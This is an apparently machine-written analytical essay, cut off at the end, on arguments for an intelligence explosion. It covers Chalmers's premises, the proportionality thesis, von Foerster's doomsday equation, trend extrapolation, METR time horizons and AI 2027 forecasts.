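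The other argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. But observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so people would see the same success even if it had required a freak accident. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on Chalmers's paper, reports that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom partly rescued the argument by pointing to useful traits that evolved more than once on Earth. Chalmers agreed that octopus intelligence is evidence of this kind but decided to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

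Chalmers supports the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Computer programs and learning algorithms, however, nearly always leave room for improvement.

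The case for AI and the case for AI+ therefore draw on different technologies. Emulation is Chalmers's main reason for thinking AI is possible, but it does not lead to AI+ by itself. He gets to AI+ by supposing that emulated researchers on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method. This extra step is plausible, but it does not appear in the three premises. It matters less if AI comes from machine learning, which Chalmers also listed as a possible route and which has produced the leading systems of 2026.

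### From one generation to the next

Good's argument depends on repetition, but as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out, Good left this implicit. Chalmers spells it out as a mathematical induction, in which one shows that something holds in a first case and that each case leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever or whatever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The steps are:

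- If AI+ exists, then AI₁ exists.
- For every *n* above 0, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If the series continues without end, it eventually includes AI++.

The opening step is true by definition, and the last is true if enough increases of δ add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. Nearly all the doubt concerns the middle step. It requires that a machine δ more intelligent than its creator can design a system δ more intelligent than any its creator could design. This assumes that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. The induction sets no limit on how long each generation takes, so he adds that the machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

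### Why the proportionality thesis carries the weight

The proportionality thesis has to hold at every generation between AI+ and AI++, whereas the equivalence premise and the extension premise each have to come true only once. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, so a reader who finds it easy to believe that one machine could design a slightly better one has considered only one of the 49 steps. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it started.

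Chalmers supports the thesis briefly. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to produce breakthroughs that would make the next gain larger than 10 per cent. As an example, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that gains would stay large over a long series of machines. He adds that the example concerns design ability, not intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Nor is it obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example does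 not include even one full turn of the loop. Thorstad is right on all these points, but they show only that Chalmers gave the thesis little support, not that it is false.

In 2012 Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come close when he argued that the induction fails because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. This is logically mistaken because Chalmers had defined each generation as at least δ above the last, and a fixed amount added often enough will pass any limit. But the definition doesn't guarantee that such machines will exist, so McDermott's worry is just as serious when he directs it at the middle step, where Chalmers asserts that each machine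 will have a successor at least δ better.

McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he had used extendibility only to get from AI to AI+, for which a small improvement is enough, and that he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods. He also argued that even if machines could not get much more intelligent than people, hundreds of them running fast enough might do in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought this would be quite close to a singularity, and many people would agree. However, it is a speed explosion among many machines, so a defender who relies on it is no longer defending Good's claim that intelligence itself would explode.

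Chalmers's argument works if people can build a machine with some property that lets it build a better machine with the same property, and if this can continue for, say, a hundred generations. The proportionality thesis does not have to hold for every possible system or forever. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for such a property and argues that self-reference is part of what a system needs for its self-improvement to compound rather than degenerate. The restricted thesis is easier to believe than the general one, but anyone who relies on it has to say what the property is and why people should expect to build a machine that has it.

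### Choosing a scale, or doing without intelligence

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk in New York and complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. He also objected that "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to "X is true unless something proves it isn't". The published paper answers much of this, since it defines the three levels and limits what counts as a defeater. But its definition of AI++ compares the distance from mouse to human with the distance from human to machine, and that comparison has no fixed meaning without a chosen scale of intelligence.

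Suppose a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human scores 100, and each generation of machines adds 10 points. The human is 99 points above the mouse, so AI++ starts at 199, and the machines reach it in ten generations. If we instead use a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances, AI++ starts at 10,000, because the human has 100 times the mouse's score. The same machines then need 990 generations. Their steps shrink on this scale, and the last is about a hundredth the size of the first. There is no fixed minimum step, so the middle premise of the induction is false, even though the machines have not changed.

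Chalmers himself notes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore restricts it to measures that agree well enough with ordinary judgements for the conclusion to mean that machines will be far more intelligent than people. This is reasonable, but ordinary judgements are about who is cleverer, and hardly ever about whether one person is 10 per cent or ten times as clever as another, which is what a proportionality thesis needs. Ord finds that recent mathematical models have often avoided this difficulty by tracking how efficiently AI uses computing power. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says that the lack of models of an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

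Chalmers has another version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It uses a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity *H* that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. Let *G*(*x*) be the amount of *G* that a system *x* has, and let *G′*(*x*) be the highest amount of *G* in any system that *x* could create. Then *G* amplifies itself, starting from us, if

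G′(us) > G(us)

and if, for any two systems *a* and *b* in the line that we start,

whenever G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Under the first condition, people can build a machine that exceeds them in *G* by some factor δ greater than 1. Under the second, the best system that this machine can build exceeds the best that people can build by at least the same factor. Repeating the step *n* times multiplies the original *G* by at least δⁿ. If a high enough *G* guarantees any given level of *H*, then *H* explodes too, though perhaps more slowly. For example, if δ is 1.1 and a hundredfold rise in *H* needs a thousandfold rise in *G*, then *H* takes 73 generations to rise a hundredfold, while *G* takes 49.

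The second condition of this version is still the proportionality thesis, which compares ratios and so still depends on the scale. But this version lets researchers examine particular abilities. For example, they can give programs programming tasks and check whether the programs that do better also build better programmers. It also separates the explosion from its consequences. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it brought no improvement in science or in making peace, and Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question. He adds that the links can be indirect. Skill at design probably does not make a machine happy, but it might enable the machine to create happy ones.

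### An objection from computability

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, tried to show that the argument is wrong in principle. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and mathematicians can define imaginary machines that compute things no Turing machine can. Bringsjord argued that a machine equivalent to a Turing machine can never create one of these more powerful machines, and concluded that no series of machines starting from ordinary AI can reach AI++.

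Chalmers replied that a system's computational class does not determine how intelligent it is. If human brains are at the Turing level, then Einstein and a mouse belong to the same class, which therefore includes an enormous range of intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of that range. Bringsjord also argued that people are already above the Turing level, so ordinary AI can't catch up with them. But if people are natural systems, their brains must exceed that level by some natural process, and engineers could try to use the same process in a machine.

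This reply succeeds because Bringsjord's main argument depends on a technical meaning of "intelligence" that has little to do with the original question. The proof about algorithmic complexity that Yudkowsky criticised has the same flaw.

### Whether the conclusion is too weak to matter

Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, agreed that mental capacities will increase vastly within centuries, but thought that Chalmers's analysis added little because anyone could predict this by extending historical trends. IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and civilisation can already do far more than it once could.

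Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the time limit. Three hundred years of the Flynn effect would add 90 IQ points, which might take people to the level of AI+ but not AI++. Culture may have produced as large a gain as that from mouse to human, but it took 100,000 years, and Chalmers said that Hanson gave no argument for expecting another within centuries. This is slightly unfair, because Hanson pointed out that the human economy or population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era, and that another such change could bring doublings every few months. But his argument rests on only two earlier changes and includes no cause for the next one, whereas Chalmers at least identifies a cause in his premises, which people can investigate.

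### The superteacher

After Chalmers discussed the argument at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that the same reasoning might apply to teaching. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

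Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so the reasoning must contain an error. The counterpart of the equivalence premise is true, since human-level teachers exist. The counterpart of the extension premise is doubtful, because there may be no simple way to extend a course that trains competent teachers into one that produces a superteacher. The counterpart of the proportionality thesis is the least plausible. If teachers who were 10 per cent better had produced pupils who were 10 per cent better teachers still, then after the roughly one hundred 25-year generations since Socrates, teachers would now be nearly 14,000 times as good as they were then.

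Whether the thesis also fails for machines depends on why it fails for teachers. One likely reason is that every pupil starts from scratch with an ordinary human brain, which a teacher can train but not enlarge. Designers of machines, by contrast, can change the size, speed and structure of what they build, and copy each improvement exactly into the next machine.

Another possible reason is that people find it hard to tell which of two excellent teachers is better, and harder still to tell which trains better teachers. Self-improving machines may face the same difficulty. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can generate plenty of changes to itself, but something independent has to determine which are improvements. When a program learns a game by playing against itself, the rules of the game determine who won.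 In a broad intelligence explosion, the part of the system that judges success might itself have to improve, and it is much less clear what would judge that improvement. The parody therefore casts little doubt on rapid self-improvement at tasks with an independent test, but more on an explosion in abilities such as wisdom, for which no good test exists.

### What the reconstruction achieved

Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics in his reply to the 26 contributions to the symposium on his paper. Three of them engaged his premises in detail: Bringsjord, McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who thought the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn objected that intelligence is more than information processing. Greenfield emphasised understanding, Heylighen the body and Nunn culture. Chalmers answered that none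 of his premises equates intelligence with information processing. He said the arguments still apply if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout, and that people can give a machine a body and a culture if it needs them.

Chalmers thought he had partly succeeded in getting sceptics to say what they rejected. Sceptics could still ignore his numbered premises, but the premises made it easier for other people to work out which one an objection applied to. He put the AI researcher Igor Aleksander among those who had not really engaged with his arguments. Awret, who edited the symposium, read Aleksander as objecting to the amplification premise by claiming that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. Readers can check which of them is right by comparing Aleksander's article with one sentence of Chalmers's argument, which they could not have done with Good's paragraph.

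A valid form does not make the premises true, however. In the same symposium, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. He reasoned that the universe must end in collapse, and that the collapse can obey the second law of thermodynamics only if intelligent beings steer it. Carbon-based life could not survive so late, so the beings must be artificial. Chalmers thought most physicists would question several of these claims, including the claim that the universe must collapse. Tipler's conclusion is no more certain than the doubtful physics it depends on. Chalmers also noticed that artificial intelligence at or below the human level might be enough to steer the collapse, so there might be no intelligence explosion even if all the physics is correct.

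### The charge of faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord argued in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, and later with Bello, that people who expect a singularity do so on faith. They recognise three grounds for believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen. Rationalists require a proof or other deductive argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. Because they think the arguments for the singularity fail, and nobody has perceived one, they conclude that believers are fideists. They think such faith may be acceptable in religion but is out of place in science.

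A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* replied that the paper acknowledges arguments for the singularity and tries to debunk them. A person who believes something because of a bad argument is mistaken, but is not relying on faith. If Bringsjord and Bringsjord can show that the arguments fail, they don't need to accuse believers of relying on faith, and if they can't, the accusation is false.

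Their three grounds also leave out evidence that falls short of proof, which is the basis for most beliefs about the future. Nobody can perceive the sea level of 2100 or deduce it with certainty, yet forecasts of it are not based on faith. Vinge replied similarly that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

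In 2011, Bringsjord and Bringsjord cited one piece of evidence against the singularity, which was that a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. Language models have since become better at it than toddlers. If the toddler's advantage was evidence against a singularity, its reversal must be some evidence for one.

The charge is fairer when someone claims certainty. Someone who thinks Chalmers's premises are probably true but calls a singularity inevitable is more confident than the premises justify. So is someone who doubts one premise and calls the whole idea impossible.

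### Reconstructing an argument fairly

Anyone can do for another argument what Chalmers did for Good's. Suppose somebody says, "AI already helps to build AI, so a singularity is certain." The first half is true. Ord cites cases in which people have used AI to find better training methods, to multiply matrices more efficiently and to write code for new AI systems. The following steps bring out what the second half needs:

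1. Write down the conclusion first, with the event, date and conditions that the speaker would accept. If the speaker gave none and is not there to ask, choose the mildest version that fits the words.
2. Add premises until the conclusion follows, using the weakest ones that will do. In this case they include that AI will take over the rest of the research, that the gains will stay large from one generation to the next, and that nobody will stop the work. Because the speaker said "certain", each of these has to be certain too.
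3. Give every important word one meaning and check it in each line. "Helps to build AI" may mean writing some of the code in the premise and doing all the research by the time the speaker reaches the conclusion.
4. Separate the premises that are true by definition from those that are claims about the world, and look for evidence for the latter.
5. Use the same form of argument on another subject, such as teaching, where the conclusion is plainly false. Whichever premise fails there needs evidence of its own here.
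6. Show the result to someone who believes the conclusion. If they say that a premise is not what they meant, correct it before criticising it.

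## Testing a trend before extending it

People often support a premise such as "AI will take over the rest of the research" with a graph. They plot some measure of progress against the year, draw a curve through the points and read off a date. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois did this with world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

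### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, supposed that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, so the growth rate per person might rise with the number of people. If that rate is proportional to the population *N*, total growth is proportional to *N* squared:

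dN/dt = N²/C

where *C* is a constant. The equation is easiest to solve for 1/*N*, which changes at the rate −(1/N²)·dN/dt = −1/C. So 1/*N* falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date *T*:

1/N = (T − t)/C, and therefore N = C/(T − t)

As *t* approaches *T*, the population goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but here each doubling takes half the time remaining until *T*. If *T* is 64 years away, the next three doublings take 32, 16, and 8 years.

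To test the idea, von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, which they plotted but did not tabulate. The estimates came from encyclopaedias, almanacs and demographers' books, and the three researchers dropped any that seemed to be copied from another. They also let the data choose the exponent. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

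The exponent was so close to 1 that the simple hyperbola would have fitted nearly as well. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve. The 0.87 in the predicted date corresponds to 13 November, which Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, identifies as von Foerster's birthday. The choice of day was a joke, since the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

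The paper makes its forecast sound safer than it was by saying that it extends the evidence only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That figure is correct in years since the birth of Christ, but the curve doubles about five times in the first 1,958 years and infinitely many times in the next 69.

### Right for thirty years

The formula's values can be compared with the United Nations' present estimates:

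| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

An error of 6 per cent after thirty years is impressive. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed the forecast for years, published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists it among the replies and follow-ups.

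Part of this success was luck. In 1960 the actual population was already above the curve, because death rates had dropped quickly after the Second World War. Population also has momentum. The many children born in the 1950s and 1960s grew up and had children, so the total kept climbing steeply after families had begun to shrink, and anyone who expected it to level off early was wrong for decades.

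The formula had begun to fail almost as soon as it was published. It requires the population growth rate to rise every year, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, says that the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s. By 1990 it was down to about 1.8 per cent. The total population fell behind the formula only around 1993, so comparing growth rates could have revealed the failure a generation earlier than comparing totals.

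The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. For most of history, better technology and more food had meant more surviving children, the feedback that the equation describes. In the twentieth century, richer and better-educated parents whose children were likely to survive chose smaller families. The equation contains only the population and the date, so this change could not have been predicted from it.

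Von Foerster and his colleagues did not believe the population would become infinite. Under their title, they wrote that the prediction holds if population "grows as it has grown", and for fun they ran the curve backwards to a first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They seriously argued that technology would keep feeding people, so the real danger was crowding. They wanted governments to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, mostly because of parents' own choices.

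### A peak in place of infinity

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, fitted the equation again with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found no single law covering two thousand years. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, and then its growth slowly sped up. Growth was hyperbolic in von Foerster's sense only from about 1700 to 2000. Over that period 1/*N* falls almost in a straight line, which would reach zero in 2030 if extended. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population until 2000. That fits his explanation, but two quantities that both rise steeply for three centuries will often appear to move together.

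After 2000 the points leave the line. Yakovenko therefore replaces the formula with

N = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

where *T* is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030 this curve is almost the same as the old one, but instead of going to infinity it peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. It then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The peak in Yakovenko's forecast already looks too low. A Slovenian news report, *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, puts today's population at about 8.3 billion, although the World Bank figures he uses are slightly lower than the UN's. The steep fall is also doubtful, because it comes from the symmetry of the formula he chose. The formula has no term for births or deaths, so his forecast is the same kind as the one he was correcting.

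### Five questions about a trend

The doomsday equation suggests five questions to ask before extending any trend:

1. Does the plotted quantity measure what the claim is about?
2. Do other curves fit the data about equally well?
3. How has the curve done on data that arrived after somebody fitted it?
4. What drove the trend?
5. What would end it, and which measurement would show this first?

Population data up to 2000 are compatible with curves that reach infinity twenty years apart. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette had tried fitting the data with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date gave a decent fit once they adjusted the exponent, which came out at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

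Telling an exponential curve from an S-shaped one at an early stage is even harder. The usual S-curve, the logistic, grows exponentially at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every period. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
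| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After six periods the first and last columns differ by only 6 per cent, which is as small as the scatter in von Foerster's data. An observer has by then seen the quantity grow sixtyfold but still can't tell whether a ceiling exists, let alone how high it is. This is why Kurzweil and Modis could predict such different futures from much the same history. To choose between the curves, a forecaster needs information from outside the graph, such as how much electricity the next steps will use and how much is available.

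### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), published three years before the doomsday paper, Karl Popper distinguished trends from laws and used population growth as an example of a trend. He held that a law states what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is only a fact about what happened in one place over one period. A trend that has lasted hundreds or thousands of years may therefore change within a decade, and he thought scientists cannot base predictions on a trend's existence alone. He complained that people who prophesy the course of history forget the conditions on which a trend depends because they can't imagine those conditions changing.

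The population record supports Popper's argument about as well as any example could, but trends still have some value. Popper accepted that someone who has explained a trend can predict that it will last as long as the conditions behind it do. Even an unexplained trend is evidence, because a forecaster can check how often similar trends continued and how far they departed from their earlier course.

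J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They treated each cost as falling at a steady percentage rate with random shocks on top. Then they went back to past dates, made forecasts using only the preceding years, and compared the forecasts with what followed. In the simplest version of their model, a forecaster who estimates the rate from *m* years of data and looks τ years ahead makes errors whose variance is proportional to

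τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated rate, which matters more in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks. With ten years of data, the typical error is about four times as large for a forecast ten years ahead as for one year ahead, and more than seven times as large for twenty years. These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply. If one-year forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, ten-year forecasts are wrong by a factor of about 2.2 and twenty-year forecasts by about 3.8. Shocks that persist from year to year, which Farmer and Lafond also model, make the errors larger.

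This answers Popper's objection for solar panel prices, where forecasters have decades of records and many comparable cases. It doesn't carry over easily to a machine that can do all AI research, since nobody has earlier cases from which to measure the forecasting error.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in current singularity arguments is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the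 model itself takes.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

Later data showed that the original curve was too slow, the opposite of von Foerster's error. Doubling every seven months from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. Individual forecasters also underestimated progress. A METR researcher published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by February her software engineering forecasts already seemed to her much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early in the year,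 calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure is still tenfold a year.

The post expects a slowdown because one source of the trend's growth has a limit. Developers have been devoting a growing share of their computing budget to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. They can raise that share from 1 per cent to 10 and perhaps to 50, but not beyond 100. Once the share stops rising, that source of extra growth disappears, though others may replace it.

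There is more dispute about whether the horizon measures what a singularity argument needs. METR itself lists ways in which its original tasks differed from real work, and Witkin emphasizes them in *Against the METR graph*. A program could score every task. No task involved working with other agents, and few involved scarce resources or penalties for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

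OpenAI's records of its own research offer a check. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed the following shares of tasks without human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Since agents failed on slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, their horizon on this work was probably a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening. He is right that the gap is large. But the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so by this measure the length of task they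 could do at least doubled in seven months. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. Witkin's conclusion is therefore too strong, since agents have improved on both the benchmark and the real work, though at different rates.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR's new tasks also tested judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at tasks of this kind too, but a time horizon in hours does not capture that progress well. Choosing what to research may be the last part of AI research that machines take over.

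The graph could also become unreliable while progress continues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the measure, had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Without tasks that a model fails, nobody can estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66.

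### Two years ahead

Suppose the horizon is 27 hours now. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 6.7 times in two years and reach about 2,700 hours, which is more than a working year. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, it will double 3.4 times in two years and reach about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. Both rates come from METR's data at different times, but the resulting forecasts differ by a factor of nine.

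The starting point matters as much. Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours, which spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the faster rate. A stricter standard of success also lowers the figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the second number.

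A horizon of 2,700 hours would mean that a model succeeded half the time on year-long tasks resembling METR's, if METR could find such tasks and pay people to complete them. It would not show that AI could do any job that takes a person a year, or that AI research had sped up. The effect on research depends on how much of it consists of such tasks and what limits the rest. Inferring a transformation of human affairs would require even more assumptions, and the graph provides no direct evidence for one.

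### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the next few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it as one in which coding agents speed up AI research enough to start an intelligence explosion, which passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. One of the timeline models behind the scenario extrapolated METR's horizons and gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

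The table shows the effect of applying that 10 per cent to today's figures. It starts from a horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, and gives the later horizon in hours.

| Months ahead | Each doubling 10% slower | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 220 | 270 | 390 |
| 24 | 1,100 | 2,700 | 37,000 |
| 36 | 4,200 | 28,000 | infinite |

After a year the three forecasts are within a factor of two of one another, so we could not tell them apart with a measurement as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. After three years the forecast in the right-hand column is infinite. It follows the doomsday equation again, with an exponent of about 6.6 instead of 0.99. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months.

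In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal objected that this curve fitted the past data poorly and that the date it predicted hardly depended on what AI could do at the start. The table supports the second objection. With the same first doubling time, the right-hand column becomes infinite after 36 months whether the horizon starts at 27 hours or at one second.

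The forecasters had two reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. A machine that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards if such a machine is ever to arrive. They also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Both points are plausible, and Lifland kept the curve as a serious possibility while accepting some of titotal's technical corrections. But neither point shows that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the reduction were 5 per cent, the horizon would become infinite in six years instead of three.

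The forecasters have since changed their dates several times. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that their December 2025 model moved autonomous coding into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he had already expected a date later than 2027 when the group published the scenario. In February 2026 they judged that progress was about two-thirds as fast as expected, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports their revised range for general AI as 2029 to 2032.

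Then, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a forecast of 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive that year, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The largest influence on the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the original scenario.

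Within twenty months, these forecasters, who are careful and study the question full time, moved their expected dates several years later and then earlier again. The dates are not strictly comparable, because the milestones differ. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration like the one that occurred. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and these forecasters publish their reasons, but none of them could have justified being certain about the year at any point in that period.

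The November revision also depends on the choice of curve. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who plots only Anthropic's released models can read them as showing a single jump at the Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. A single jump gives no reason to expect further acceleration. He thinks this reading fails once the unreleased models are included, and he may well be right, but outsiders can't fit the rival curves themselves because of Anthropic's redactions.

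## Testing the mechanism of self-improvement

Someone who knows the mechanism behind a trend can work out when growth should continue and when it should stop. The feedback in the doomsday equation worked only while parents kept having as many children as they could feed, so a demographer who had written down that condition in 1960 would have known to watch family size.

Good's loop, the mechanism in singularity arguments, can speed up, run steadily or die away, depending on how much each pass adds and how long each pass takes. People often describe it as if it could only speed up.

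### One loop, four outcomes

Suppose a machine starts with an ability of 1, and each generation designs the next. The table shows the ability reached under four assumptions about the gains.

| Gain in each generation | After 5 | After 25 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, ... | 1.78 | 2,700 | no limit |
| 10% every time | 1.61 | 10.8 | no limit |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, ... | 1.48 | 2.47 | 2.65 |
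| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

All four rows are cases of self-improvement, because in each one every machine builds a better one. Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires at least the second row. After five generations the values in the top three rows are still fairly close, and someone with rough measurements could easily mistake one row for another.

The pace of improvement also depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose the gains are a steady 10 per cent and the first generation lasts a month. If every generation takes a month, ability rises elevenfold in 25 months. If each takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the same rise takes more than eight years, and ability climbs in a straight line. If each takes 10 per cent less time, infinitely many generations fit into ten months. Hanson's old worry that each step might get harder faster than the machines get smarter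 is about which of these cases is the real one.

### A model with a threshold

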